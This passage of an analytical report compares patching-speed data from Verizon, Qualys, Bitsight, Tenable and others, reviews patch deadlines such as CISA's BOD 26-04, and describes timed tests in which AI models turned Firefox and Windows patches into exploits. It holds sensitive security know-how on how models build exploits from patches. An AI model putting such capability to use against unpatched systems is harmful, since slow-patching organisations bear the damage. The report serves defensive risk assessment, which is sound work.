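A bigger problem is that the median depends on which list of zero-days one uses. The 9-day median appears to come from Google's list of 380. In a larger list kept by Cybersecurity Help, vendors patched 71.3% of the flaws on the same day, so the median is zero. The larger list includes 354 of the flaws on Google's list, so the two lists probably use different discovery dates.

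Older studies also found that a minority of fixes were slow. Li and Paxson's 2017 analysis of 4,080 fixes for 3,094 flaws found 26.4% still unpatched 30 days after disclosure, according to *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026). *Talos* (2017) put the share at a third and found that nine of the flaws took two to six attempts to fix correctly, so the first patch doesn't always end the exposure. Nappa and colleagues studied 1,593 flaws in 2015 and reported a median of 11 days and a maximum of 118 days between patch releases. Those figures don't measure how long users took to install the patches.

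A fix may also have to pass through several organisations before anyone can install it. Linux distributions, for example, package other people's software for their users. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that the distributions released fixes for flaws in the 13 large organisations' products a median of one day after publication, but 17% of these flaws still had no fix from the distributions after 90 days.

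Fixes take longer to reach Android phones. *Aftershock* measured a median of 21.5 days from the original Linux fix to Android's common kernel, and 181 days to a release for Google's Pixel phones. The Pixel figure comes from only eight combinations of flaw and phone. Owners then still had to install the update.

### What Verizon and Qualys measured

The best-known figures on how quickly organisations install patches come from the telecoms company Verizon. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors supplied data on more than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). In 31% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, the most common route.

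Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026) reports that the patching figures come from separate data, more than a billion scan records from over 13,000 organisations. They cover only flaws in CISA's KEV catalog. Organisations fully remediated 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43.

Zafran also reports that the share of flaws organisations had not fixed at all rose from 12% to 16%. By subtraction, the share they had fixed on only some machines rose from 50% to 58%. The fall in full remediation therefore came mostly from organisations that started patching and didn't finish.

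Qualys, which sells software for finding and patching flaws, contributed more than a billion records to Verizon's analysis. Qualys published a longer version of the analysis in an appendix to *The Broken Physics of Remediation*. Each record is an instance, meaning one flaw on one machine. The data cover four years, each running from November to October. The number of instances grew from 68.7 million in the first year to 527.3 million in the fourth.

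In the year to October 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. About 9%, or 47 million instances, were still open after a year. However, the median time from detection to closure was 9 days in both years.

### Why 43 days, 9 days and 35% can all be true

Suppose an organisation has 23 machines with the same flaw, and its scanner finds them all on the day CISA lists the flaw. The organisation patches the twelfth machine on day 9, the fifteenth on day 28 and the last on day 43. The median time to patch is 9 days, but eight of the 23 machines (35%) are still unpatched at the end of day 28.

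So the three figures could describe a single patching effort. In the real data they also have different starting dates and leave out different cases:

| Figure for 2025 | What it counts | Start | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 43 days | One flaw across a whole organisation | Not given in Verizon's summary | Flaws the organisation has not fully patched |
| Median of 9 days | One flaw on one machine | First detection by a scanner | Instances still open |
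| 35% open at day 28 | One flaw on one machine | CISA listing | Nothing (earlier patches count as closed on day 0) |

Verizon's median of 43 days must leave out unfinished cases. Organisations had fully remediated only 26% of the flaws, and a median over all of them cannot be calculated until at least half are remediated. The typical time to finish is therefore longer than 43 days.

The 9-day median also covers only closed instances. Qualys counted 480.2 million of those in 2025, so about 240 million, or 46% of all instances, had closed within nine days of detection. Counting from CISA's listing gives a median of 13 days, again for closed instances only, up from 10 days the year before. Whether patching slowed therefore depends on whether the count starts at detection or at CISA's listing.

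The difference between machines and organisations also explains why only 26% of flaws were fully remediated when 91% of instances were closed. If an organisation has 14 affected machines and each has a 91.1% chance of getting the patch, independently of the others, the chance that all 14 get it is

$$0.911^{14}\approx 0.27$$

Even a small share of missed machines spoils a large share of the totals, although real machines aren't independent and organisations differ greatly in size. Zafran describes the 26% as a share of instances, which is hard to reconcile with Qualys's closure rate.

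### A fast start and a long tail

This table shows the share of instances still open at each point after CISA listed the flaw, for years ending in October. The day 0 figures are Qualys's count of open instances divided by the year's total.

| Days since listing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 92% | 80% | 86% |
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
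| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The first year is unusual because the catalog had just opened. In 2025, organisations closed about half of all instances in the first 28 days after listing, but only another 26% in the following eleven months. At the pace of the first 28 days, the share open would have fallen below 5% by day 91, and only about 4,000 of the 527 million instances would have been open after a year, instead of the actual 47 million.

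The machines that get patched late are therefore not just unlucky members of the same group. Qualys suggests that many of them run old or critical systems, have no clear owner, or can be updated only in scheduled maintenance windows. (Patching times do differ greatly between kinds of system.)

A single average hides this pattern and can fall even when fixes are taking longer. From 2024 to 2025, the mean time from detection to closure fell from 32.0 days to 23.6, although a larger share of instances was open at every point in the table. The mean, like the 9-day median, covers only closed instances, so leaving more of the slow cases open would lower it, as would closing cases faster. Qualys interprets the drop as a sign that organisations moved faster.

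On the 2025 curve, moving an attack from day 28 to day 7 raises the share of vulnerable machines from 35% to 68%. Moving an attack six months earlier, from day 364 to day 182, raises the share only from 9% to 13%.

In Qualys's case study of Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool, 70% of the exposure after disclosure came after day 23, even though organisations had patched most of their vulnerable machines by then. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines. Adding up the days each one stayed vulnerable gives about 6,200 machine-days in the first 23 days after disclosure and 14,600 in the rest of the year. Machine-days are the better measure of exposure to attackers who keep scanning for months, while the number of machines vulnerable on the day of the attack matters more for an attacker who strikes once, early.

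The end of the 2025 curve may look worse than it should. Between days 280 and 364 the open share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%, and Qualys concludes that the remaining 47 million instances are no longer moving towards a fix. But flaws that CISA listed in October 2025 had been in the catalog for only about seven months when Verizon's report came out in May 2026. If the calculation keeps their unpatched instances in the count as open, the tail will be too high and too flat. (Qualys acknowledges the short follow-up but thinks it makes the tail look slightly better than it is.)

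The counts suggest that this did happen. In the 2025 data, 47.3 million instances were open at day 364 and 47.1 million when observation ended, so organisations closed very few after day 364. For 2024, the figures were 15.1 million and 10.7 million, so organisations closed almost 30% of the instances still open at that point.

The curve is also poorly suited to judging AI models because it starts only at CISA's listing, while a model that turns patches into exploits could be useful from the day of the patch. Owners have less reason to hurry before the listing, and in 2025 they had closed only 14% of instances by the end of the listing day. A curve that started at patch release would be more useful, but Qualys has not published one, and it would be hard to build from open data, since Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found so few patch dates. The existing curve also leaves out machines that nobody scans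 for vulnerabilities.

### Has patching reached a limit?

Organisations fix only 30% to 40% of instances in the first week after detection. runZero's *Beyond Bugs* (2026) quotes Verizon's suggestion that its first-week results might be an early measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, meaning a theoretical limit. In Qualys's data, the share still open after the first week stayed between 58% and 64% in all four years, while the number of instances grew almost eightfold. Qualys attributes this to testing, approvals and maintenance windows, which take time however urgent the patch is.

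The stable share of instances closed in the first week is evidence against a simple shortage of staff. If teams could install only a fixed number of patches, that share would have fallen sharply as the work grew. Instead, teams closed 168 million instances by day 7 after listing in 2025, up from 26.5 million in 2022. Procedures that make most patches wait, regardless of how many there are, would produce a stable share.

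The stable average of 30% to 40% doesn't show what the best organisations can do, because it combines fast and slow ones. Abbasi, writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, acknowledges that a minority consistently do better than average. If the mix of fast and slow organisations stays the same, the average will too, even if most could patch faster. A convincing test would compare manual and automated patching of the same flaws on similar machines, but Qualys's report doesn't include one.

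Verizon also attributes slow patching to "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* also describes rising demand and stagnant productivity in fixing flaws.

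Organisations in Qualys's data closed 68% more instances in 2025 than in 2024, nearly keeping pace with a 78% rise in the total. If they had closed only as many as in 2024, 46% of instances would have stayed open, rather than 9%.

The growth in instances may also overstate how much each organisation's workload grew. The main part of Qualys' report attributes the growth partly to covering more organisations, but according to its appendix, the number of organisations grew only modestly and most of the increase came from more exposure within each one. Verizon's figures for the median organisation, which imply about 45% more flaws in a year, are a better guide to workload.

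Part of the apparent slowdown in 2025 arose because organisations had patched a smaller share of machines before the listing. On day 7 after listing, the open share was 8.1 percentage points higher than in 2024, but 5.4 points of that gap already existed on day 0. One possible reason is the shorter time from publication to CISA listing in Rapid7's data, which would have left owners less time to patch beforehand. Measured from detection, the open share on day 7 rose by only 1.9 points.

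The slowdown after the first week is harder to dismiss. Of the instances still open on day 7, organisations closed 55% by day 28 in 2024 and 49% in 2025. Either a heavier workload or a shift towards flaws in systems that are hard to patch would have this effect.

Dataminr's *What the 2026 Verizon DBIR Is Really Telling CISOs* attributes slower patching to poor prioritisation rather than a lack of capacity. This is plausible, because sixteen flaws a year is only about one every three weeks. But a single flaw can affect hundreds of machines, and organisations have many other flaws to patch (vendors and researchers disclosed about 48,000 in 2025). Verizon and Qualys have the records to test these explanations by checking whether organisations whose workload did not grow also slowed down.

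Most of the companies interpreting these figures sell a remedy. Qualys and Tenable, both contributors, sell patching tools, and Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) recommends the company's own platform. Abbasi argues that no incremental investment in staff, tools or process can close the gap, and that organisations need an automated "Risk Operations Center", which Qualys also sells. A seller of automation benefits if customers believe that manual patching has reached a limit, but this is no reason to reject the counts.

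The evidence fits a growing workload better than a fixed limit, although slow procedures probably explain why the first-week share barely moves. Thresholds could treat a fixed limit as a constant, but a curve that depends on workload will shift. The share open at day 28 fell from 35% to 27% and rose back to 35% within two years, before the large increase in disclosed flaws in 2026.

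## How patching times differ between sectors and kinds of system

Overall patching curves combine organisations and products with very different patching times. Technology firms usually fix exploited flaws fastest, while local governments and schools are among the slowest. But the product often matters more than the sector. Even the slowest sectors took only about a week on average to fix a flaw in one Fortinet product, while the fastest took 172 days to fix flaws in another. Because of these differences, the organisations that lose most when an AI model speeds up attacks may not be the slowest to patch.

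### Sector figures

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) offers the broadest comparison. It analyses 2023 scans by Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning the internet. The scans covered 1.4 million organisations, according to Bitsight (2024), but they can detect only about a fifth of the flaws in CISA's catalog, all in internet-facing systems.

In Bitsight's data, organisations took a median of 174 days to fix an exploited flaw and 621 days to fix other flaws. The 174-day figure is four times Verizon's median of 43 days, probably largely because they were calculated differently. Edwards used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts flaws that organisations had not yet fixed and so raises the median, whereas Verizon's median must leave them out. Bitsight also covers organisations that never scan for flaws themselves, and data from companies that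 sell scanners does not include them.

Patching speed varies within sectors as well as between them. Edwards reports in *CISA KEV performance in the Financial Sector* that financial firms took about four months to patch, 55 days less than the global median, but capital markets firms took 45 days. Bitsight's government category combines US federal agencies with state and local bodies. SC Media's *Accelerated patching found with CISA KEV catalog-listed flaws* reports that local governments and educational institutions were the slowest.

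Edgescan's *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026) has newer figures, from security tests of hundreds of organisations in 2025. It gives the mean time from detecting a flaw to confirming the fix in 14 sectors. Construction was slowest at 123 days and software fastest at 53, although the lowest value in Edgescan's list is 55. The other Edgescan figures in the table below are less certain because they rest on the assumption that the list runs from the slowest sector to the fastest.

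Two more companies publish sector figures that can't be compared with these. Cobalt, which runs authorised test attacks, gives its main result in the title *Healthcare Industry Takes 8 Months to Resolve Half of Serious Vulnerabilities*. Check Point (2026) reports that 30% of utilities close critical exposures in under an hour. But only 42.6% of the critical exposures it found across all sectors were vulnerabilities, so many of those quick closures may not have been patches.

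| Sector | Bitsight, 2023: median days to fix exploited flaws | Edgescan, 2025: mean days to fix | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | About 119 | 62 (banking 73) | |
| Health care | Near the overall 174 | 57 | Half of serious test findings fixed in 8 months (Cobalt) |
| Education | Among the slowest | | |
| Government | Among the slowest | 93 | |
| Manufacturing | | 81 | |
| Technology | 93 | 53 (software) | |
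| Utilities | | 79 | 30% of organisations close critical exposures within an hour (Check Point) |

Bitsight and Edgescan both found that the technology sector patches quickly and government patches slowly. They disagree about health care, which is average in one study and second fastest in the other. Cobalt's results suggest how both could be right. Health care organisations took eight months to fix half of all serious findings, but 80% of the organisations fixed critical findings in their most important systems within a week. A sector's average therefore depends heavily on which systems and flaws a study includes.

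The mix of flaws also affects how quickly a sector appears to patch. In Bitsight's data, organisations fixed critical exploited flaws in a median of 137 days, high-severity ones in 238 and medium-severity ones in 517. Technology firms had the highest share of critical flaws, which would make them look faster even if they fixed each type no faster than other organisations. The mix can't fully explain the differences between sectors, because insurers and credit unions had few critical flaws and still patched quickly.

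Edgescan's sector figures also seem inconsistent with its overall ones. It reports means of 39 days for serious flaws in network devices and 54.8 days in applications, while its sector means range from 53 to 123 days. A combined average can't be far below the fastest sector's average, so the sector figures almost certainly cover a different set of flaws or weight them differently. They are more useful for ranking sectors than for estimating how long patching takes.

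### Why some systems take longer to patch

Browsers usually download updates in the background and install them at the next restart, so the pace depends mostly on how often people restart them. Phones can also update themselves, but the manufacturer must first add the fix to its own version of the software. This can take months, as the *Aftershock* study found for Google's Pixel phones. When a manufacturer ends support for a phone, the owner's main options are to replace it or accept the risk.

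In managed offices, an IT department decides when computers get a patch. It often tests the patch on a small group of computers first, because a faulty one could stop everyone from working, and then releases it in stages. Laptops that are switched off or rarely connect get it late, and some patches take effect only after the user restarts the computer. Until the patch takes effect, the department can turn off the vulnerable feature or block the network traffic an attack would need.

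Internet-facing servers need more care because a restart interrupts a service and a patch can break dependent applications, so many owners wait for a scheduled maintenance window. If the flaw is in an application the organisation wrote itself, its own developers have to write the fix. This may explain why Edgescan's mean is 16 days longer for applications than for network devices and hosts. Until the fix is ready, owners can filter out requests that look like attacks or take the service offline.

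Tenable compared kinds of product by the share of affected machines that organisations had not patched, counting only flaws in CISA's catalog. In nearly all the categories, more than half of the affected machines were unpatched. Development tools had the highest share, followed by hypervisors (software that runs several virtual computers on one machine) and remote management tools. Restarting a hypervisor means moving or stopping every virtual computer on it, which gives owners a reason to delay patching.

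Tenable's figures seem to contradict Qualys's finding that only 9% of instances were still open a year after listing. Tenable probably gives small categories the same weight as large ones, while Qualys counts every instance equally, so flaws on very common machines dominate its total. If so, the Qualys curve describes widely used software well but could badly underestimate exposure in less common products.

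### Network edge devices

Firewalls and the gateways that staff use to connect from home are especially awkward to patch because restarting one can cut off a whole site. Ordinary intrusion-detection software often can't monitor them either. Attackers increasingly target these systems. According to Tenable (2025), edge devices and virtual private networks accounted for 22% of breaches through known vulnerabilities in Verizon's 2025 report, up from 3% the year before.

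Tenable studied 17 exploited flaws in these devices and the software that manages them. It published the mean time to fix each group of flaws in the fastest and slowest sectors, including these:

| Product | Fastest sector | Slowest sector |
|---|---|---|
| Citrix gateway | Consulting, 160 days | Not stated |
| Fortinet firewall software | Software and internet, 172 days | Consulting, over 260 days |
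| Fortinet management server (FortiManager) | Not stated | About 7 days |
| Ivanti gateway, first two flaws | Over 260 days | Just under 300 days |
| Juniper switches and firewalls | Shipping and transport, 80 days | Food and beverage, over 420 days |
| SonicWall firewall | Engineering, 6 days | Consulting, 52 days |

Which sectors patch fastest depends on the product. Consulting firms were the fastest to fix the Citrix flaws but the slowest to fix those in Fortinet and SonicWall firewalls. Shipping companies were the fastest with Juniper products but among the slowest with a Cisco flaw. An organisation's sector is therefore a weak predictor of how quickly it will patch a particular device.

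The disruption caused by a restart could explain some of the differences between products. FortiManager controls firewalls from a separate server, so restarting it doesn't interrupt their traffic. Restarting a SonicWall firewall does interrupt traffic, but organisations still patched those in weeks. Tenable notes that ransomware groups were exploiting the SonicWall flaw, which may have made patching more urgent. In Bitsight's data, organisations fixed flaws linked to ransomware 2.5 times as fast as other exploited flaws.

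Some of Tenable's averages are hard to reconcile. Biotechnology and chemical companies took a mean of nine days to fix a third Ivanti flaw, disclosed a few weeks after patches for the first two came out, but no sector averaged less than 260 days for the first two. Updates for such devices normally include earlier fixes, so installing the patch for the third flaw should have fixed all three. The averages may come from different sets of devices, or a few very late cases may have raised some of them. Tenable also doesn't explain how it treated devices that were still unpatched.

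Slow patching of gateways can also offset good practice elsewhere. In Bitsight's data, finance had fewer exposed flaws than average overall, but many of the flaws unusually common in the sector affected gateways. Edwards suggests that financial firms maintain their websites well but neglect their gateways.

### Industrial and medical equipment

Industrial control systems run equipment such as turbines and production lines. Installing a patch can require stopping this equipment, so operators often wait for planned shutdowns that may be months apart. They may also need the supplier of the control software to confirm that an operating system patch won't disrupt that software.

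Hospitals also have trouble patching scanners and other medical devices, which often run ordinary operating systems. Staff usually can't install a patch until the manufacturer has tested it with the device's own software, because a malfunction could harm a patient. Medical and industrial equipment can stay in use long after vendors stop releasing patches for it.

The sector table has very little information about either kind of equipment. Bitsight sees only internet-facing systems, and Edgescan tests applications, network devices and hosts. Their figures for utilities and health care mostly cover websites and ordinary computers, so a short average patching time for a hospital's servers is no evidence that it patches its medical scanners quickly.

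Owners can protect a system they can't patch by putting it on a separate network, restricting who can reach it or disabling the vulnerable feature. The Center for Internet Security recommends that each decision to postpone a patch have a named owner, a written description of the alternative protection and an expiry date. The organisation postponing the patch should also review the decision automatically if the flaw enters the KEV catalog or someone publishes an exploit. This review depends on a public warning coming before the attack, which is less likely if attackers can build exploits privately in hours.

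Because of these protections, an unpatched machine isn't always exploitable, a point Edwards makes about systems that stay unpatched for years. The machines that take longest to patch therefore include some that attackers can't easily reach and others that everyone has forgotten, and scan data alone can't separate the two groups.

### Deadlines and actual behaviour

The most detailed public deadlines apply to US federal agencies. From 2021, CISA set them a deadline for fixing each flaw in the KEV catalog. From spring 2022, that deadline was usually three weeks after the flaw was listed. In June 2026, CISA replaced this rule with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack.

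The new deadlines depend on four yes-or-no questions, which Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out:

- Can someone reach the machine from outside the agency's network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attack give total control of the machine?

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that is in the catalog and gives attackers total control, and it must also check whether they have already broken in. A flaw outside the catalog can also get three days if the machine is exposed and attackers could automate an attack that gives total control. Most other catalog flaws get 14 days, and some lower-risk flaws get 60. The fix can wait until the next system upgrade if the flaw is not in the catalog, the machine is not exposed, and an attack could neither be automated nor give total control.

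CyberScoop reported that agencies have 180 days from the directive to meet these deadlines, so they have until 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for providers to adopt matching rules. CISA was already setting short deadlines before then. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, that agencies had two days left to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

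Other rules cover card payments (PCI DSS), North American electricity (NERC CIP-007), British and Australian organisations (Cyber Essentials and the Essential Eight), and products sold in the EU (the Cyber Resilience Act). Their deadlines vary widely:

| Rule | Who has to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 (2024) | Businesses that handle card data | One month from release for critical patches |
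| NERC CIP-007-6 | Operators of major electricity systems | 35 days to assess a patch, then 35 to install it or adopt a plan to reduce the risk |
| Cyber Essentials 3.2 (2025) | UK organisations seeking certification | 14 days for high-risk and critical flaws |
| Essential Eight (2023 version) | Australian government bodies, and others by choice | For internet-facing services, 48 hours if the flaw is critical or a working exploit exists, otherwise two weeks |
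| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers selling in the EU | "Without delay" |

The electricity standard allows operators to write a plan instead of installing a patch, so an operator can comply fully and still have a vulnerable system. The EU law requires manufacturers, rather than owners, to fix flaws and distribute updates during a declared support period. This should help with products that vendors would otherwise stop supporting, but owners still decide when to install many of those updates.

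Most of the EU law's duties start on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, in stages at 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. *Certifying Ghosts* argues that AI has already made fixing flaws "without delay" an unwinnable race. Its author works for a company that develops AI security agents, and the argument relies partly on the Zero Day Clock's median of zero, which exaggerates how quickly attackers exploit most flaws. The "without delay" rule is also difficult to compare with any patching curve because it sets no number of days.

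Organisations often miss deadlines when they have them. In Bitsight's 2023 data, they fixed only 40% of exploited flaws by CISA's date, which was binding only on federal agencies. Those agencies met it 63% more often than everyone else, a difference of about 15 percentage points. (Bitsight's announcement gives 56%, which matches one example in the full report. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met it 53.6% of the time and others 34.2%.)

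The 40% probably understates how many organisations patched on time. Bitsight began detecting one flaw in Microsoft's email server only in September 2023, almost three years after its disclosure. By then it could see only the organisations that had still not fixed it, so it recorded no fixes by the deadline. The rule may not be the cause of the higher rate among federal agencies, since they may differ from other organisations in size and resources.

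A three-day deadline is much shorter than the time patching usually takes. In Qualys's data for 2025, more than two thirds of instances were still open a week after listing. But according to Tenable's account of the directive, CISA tested the new system at one large agency and found that only 1% of instances fell into the three-day group, while more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. Whether agencies can meet the deadline will depend on how quickly they can find the three-day instances.

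Organizations also seem to take longer to patch than the card payment (PCI) rule allows. Edgescan found a mean of 63 days to fix serious flaws that would cause a system to fail a PCI scan, about twice the month allowed for critical patches. The comparison is inexact because a system can also fail a scan for reasons other than missing patches, such as weak encryption settings.

A deadline that starts when CISA lists a flaw also does nothing to make owners patch before the listing. Abbasi notes that the fastest organisations in Qualys's data patch without waiting for it, but overall only 12.1% of instances were closed before the listing in 2025, down from 16.6% in 2024.

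### Do the slowest organisations bear most of the added risk?

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that much of the debate about AI and hacking pays too little attention to ordinary companies. Researchers often ask whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and assume that both will invest in using it. Large technology companies may, but "trailing-edge organizations" depend on old software, employ few security staff and patch slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

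In their view, organisations that patch slowly have survived mainly because there are too few skilled attackers to target them all, and many aren't worth the effort. AI removes that protection by making each attack cheaper, allowing less skilled people to attack and making attackers harder to identify. It also shortens the time from disclosure to exploit, so slow organisations would have to patch faster than the fastest do today.

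Murphy and Stone also consider whether so many weak targets escape because attackers hold back to avoid provoking governments. They argue that this restraint will be harder to maintain as more people become able to attack, and that attackers can't reliably predict how much damage they will do. The group that attacked the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, for example, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause fuel shortages.

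The sector data support the claim that some organisations patch much more slowly than others. Bitsight's study also found that organisations with more employees fixed exploited flaws faster, as expected, but were more likely to have such a flaw. Among organisations with at least 50,000 employees, about 85% had one visible from the internet in 2023, compared with 35% of all organisations. Large organisations have more systems, so they give attackers more chances even if they patch each system sooner.

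The UK survey is weaker evidence because it covers patching policies rather than patching speed. Most British businesses are very small, and one with a few laptops that update automatically might patch within days without a written policy.

Weak organisations can also be hard to recognise from outside. Murphy and Stone's main example, the credit agency Equifax, had a security executive, IT staff and regular audits, and they think an outsider would have struggled to guess how poor its security practices were. The developers of Apache Struts, which Equifax used in its web applications, announced a critical flaw on 6 March 2017. Equifax finished patching a few days later but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had found eight deficiencies in how Equifax managed patches and recommended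 automated patching and a complete inventory of systems, but the company hadn't acted on the audit.

Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports a survey in which more than 80% of organisations that miss a 24-hour patch window said they had suffered incidents involving known flaws. This seems to support the argument, but it doesn't show that slow patching caused the incidents, because organisations that patch slowly may also have other weaknesses.

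A bigger difficulty is that faster exploits add less risk for the slowest organisations than for some faster ones, because most of the slowest organisations' machines would have been unpatched anyway. Suppose AI moves an attack from 60 days after a patch to 5 days after. If a group of organisations patches at a constant rate with a median of $m$ days, the share still vulnerable on day $t$ is $2^{-t/m}$. The table applies this to an invented group with a median of 2 days, and to Bitsight's medians for capital markets firms (45 days) and all organisations (174 days).

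| Median time to patch | Vulnerable on day 60 | Vulnerable on day 5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0% | 18% | 18 points |
| 45 days | 40% | 93% | 53 points |
| 174 days | 79% | 98% | 19 points |

The slowest group is the most exposed on both dates, but the middle group's exposure increases most when the attack comes on day 5 instead of day 60, because it would have patched many of its machines between those dates. Real patching starts fast and then slows, so the exact numbers would differ, but the reason for the pattern would still apply.

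Cheaper attacks have the opposite effect. If AI doubles the number of attacks on day 60 without making them any earlier, 79% of the slowest group would still be vulnerable to the extra attacks, compared with 40% of the middle group and almost none of the fastest. Murphy and Stone's point about cost therefore supports their conclusion more clearly than their point about speed does. A test that only times how fast a model builds an exploit could miss much of the added risk to the slowest organisations.

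## Timed experiments with AI models on patched flaws

In June 2026, Anthropic published the most direct measurement so far of how quickly AI models can turn patches into exploits. Xiao and colleagues timed the company's models on recent patches for Firefox and Windows. The strongest model, Mythos Preview, exploited 8 of 18 Firefox flaws within about 12 hours, whereas Mozilla took a median of 19 days to release those fixes after adding them to its public source code. The model also exploited 8 of 21 Windows flaws for about $2,000 each. Other tests cover many more flaws, but most report only the share a model solved, which is hard to compare with the time owners take to patch.

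### Firefox

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because it updates itself and Mozilla now ships small releases roughly weekly instead of monthly. The 18 patches fixed flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine and reached users in two releases, on 24 February and 24 March 2026. For each flaw, the models received the changed source code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They had no internet access and didn't see the advisory or the test that came with the fix. Each attempt could use up to three million tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

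Xiao and colleagues first asked six models for a proof of concept, giving each model three attempts per flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 flaws. The first success took about 12 minutes, 13 came within 40 minutes, and the last took about three hours. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic offers to the public, succeeded on 11, and the older Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2.

The models then had three attempts, with the same token budget, to turn a proof of concept into an exploit. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit just under an hour after receiving the patch and eventually exploited eight flaws. Opus 4.8 exploited two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, and the others none. Opus 4.8 was close to Mythos Preview at triggering flaws but far behind at exploiting them. A threshold based on proofs of concept would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

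The reported times are the fastest that the tests support. For each flaw, Xiao and colleagues added the shortest of three proof-of-concept times to the shortest of three exploit times. An attacker could match that total only by running three attempts at once and starting on the exploit as soon as one proof of concept succeeded. The 12-hour figure also seems to be the time for the slowest of the eight exploits, so an attacker would have to work on every flaw in parallel to match it.

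Mythos Preview would have had its first exploit 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. But timing began when the model received a change that researchers had already identified as a security fix, and an attacker would first have to find that fix.

### Windows

In the Windows test, the models had to work from compiled programs. Microsoft patched the 21 flaws in January and February 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the tested models. The models received the old and new versions of the programs, Microsoft's short advisory, and a partial reconstruction and comparison of the code made with standard tools. The reported times exclude the preparation of these files, which took about two hours in total.

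A proof of concept had to crash Windows. Mythos Preview managed this for 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 for 13 each. Mythos Preview produced its first in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200. An exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the computer. Mythos Preview produced eight for $15,700, and no other model produced any.

Xiao and colleagues compared this with Windows Autopatch, a service that manages updates for organisations. The service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices, and it forces a restart on day 11. They estimated that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any device received the update. Microsoft can move faster for the most dangerous flaws by releasing patches outside the monthly schedule or patches that need no restart.

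Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of these and a full exploit for one with the lowest rating. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings may need to change, because they are based on what human researchers can do. However, a laboratory crash doesn't show that a rating was wrong, because attackers ignore most flaws they could exploit.

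### What the Anthropic study leaves open

Both tests were easier than a real attack. The Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine on its own, while an attack on the full browser would usually have to get past further protections. All the Windows flaws require the attacker to already have some access to the computer. Xiao and colleagues timed only the exploit-building step of an attack. They also switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so those results show what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers could get from them.

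In other respects, the study may understate what models can do, because a larger token budget or more than three attempts could have produced more exploits.

The main gap is the lack of a human comparison. Xiao and colleagues cite Mandiant's 2020 analysis, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. But those times measure how long attackers took to strike, which may include weeks when nobody was working on an exploit. Measuring uplift would require experts to work on the same patches with and without the model.

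Xiao and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half the flaws in each set, the Firefox exploits took up to 12 hours, and specialists had built the test environment.

### Compiled programs and nonpublic flaws

*CyberBinGym* also uses compiled programs, with 100 older flaws from 53 open-source projects. The agents (models with tools that let them run commands) received the vulnerable and patched programs without source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found and triggered the flaw in 88 tasks and produced a working exploit in 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 flaws and exploited 6, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, triggered 64 and exploited none. GPT-5.6 took about 2.1 hours per attempt on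 average.

In a separate comparison on 20 tasks, access to the patched program raised GPT-5.6's success rate from 10% to 25%. Of the 26 successful exploits in the main test, 17 used a flaw that the patch had pointed to. In some of the others, the agent decided that the patched flaw was too weak and attacked a different one in the old version. Of the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, it could exploit only two after the researchers rebuilt them with standard protections on.

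A model may have seen old public flaws, and even their exploits, during training. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk by using five pieces of software whose flaws had no published advisories or fixes. Four contained flaws that the researchers had investigated, including some still unpatched, and the fifth was a protocol variant they constructed. Each attempt had a three-hour limit and received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

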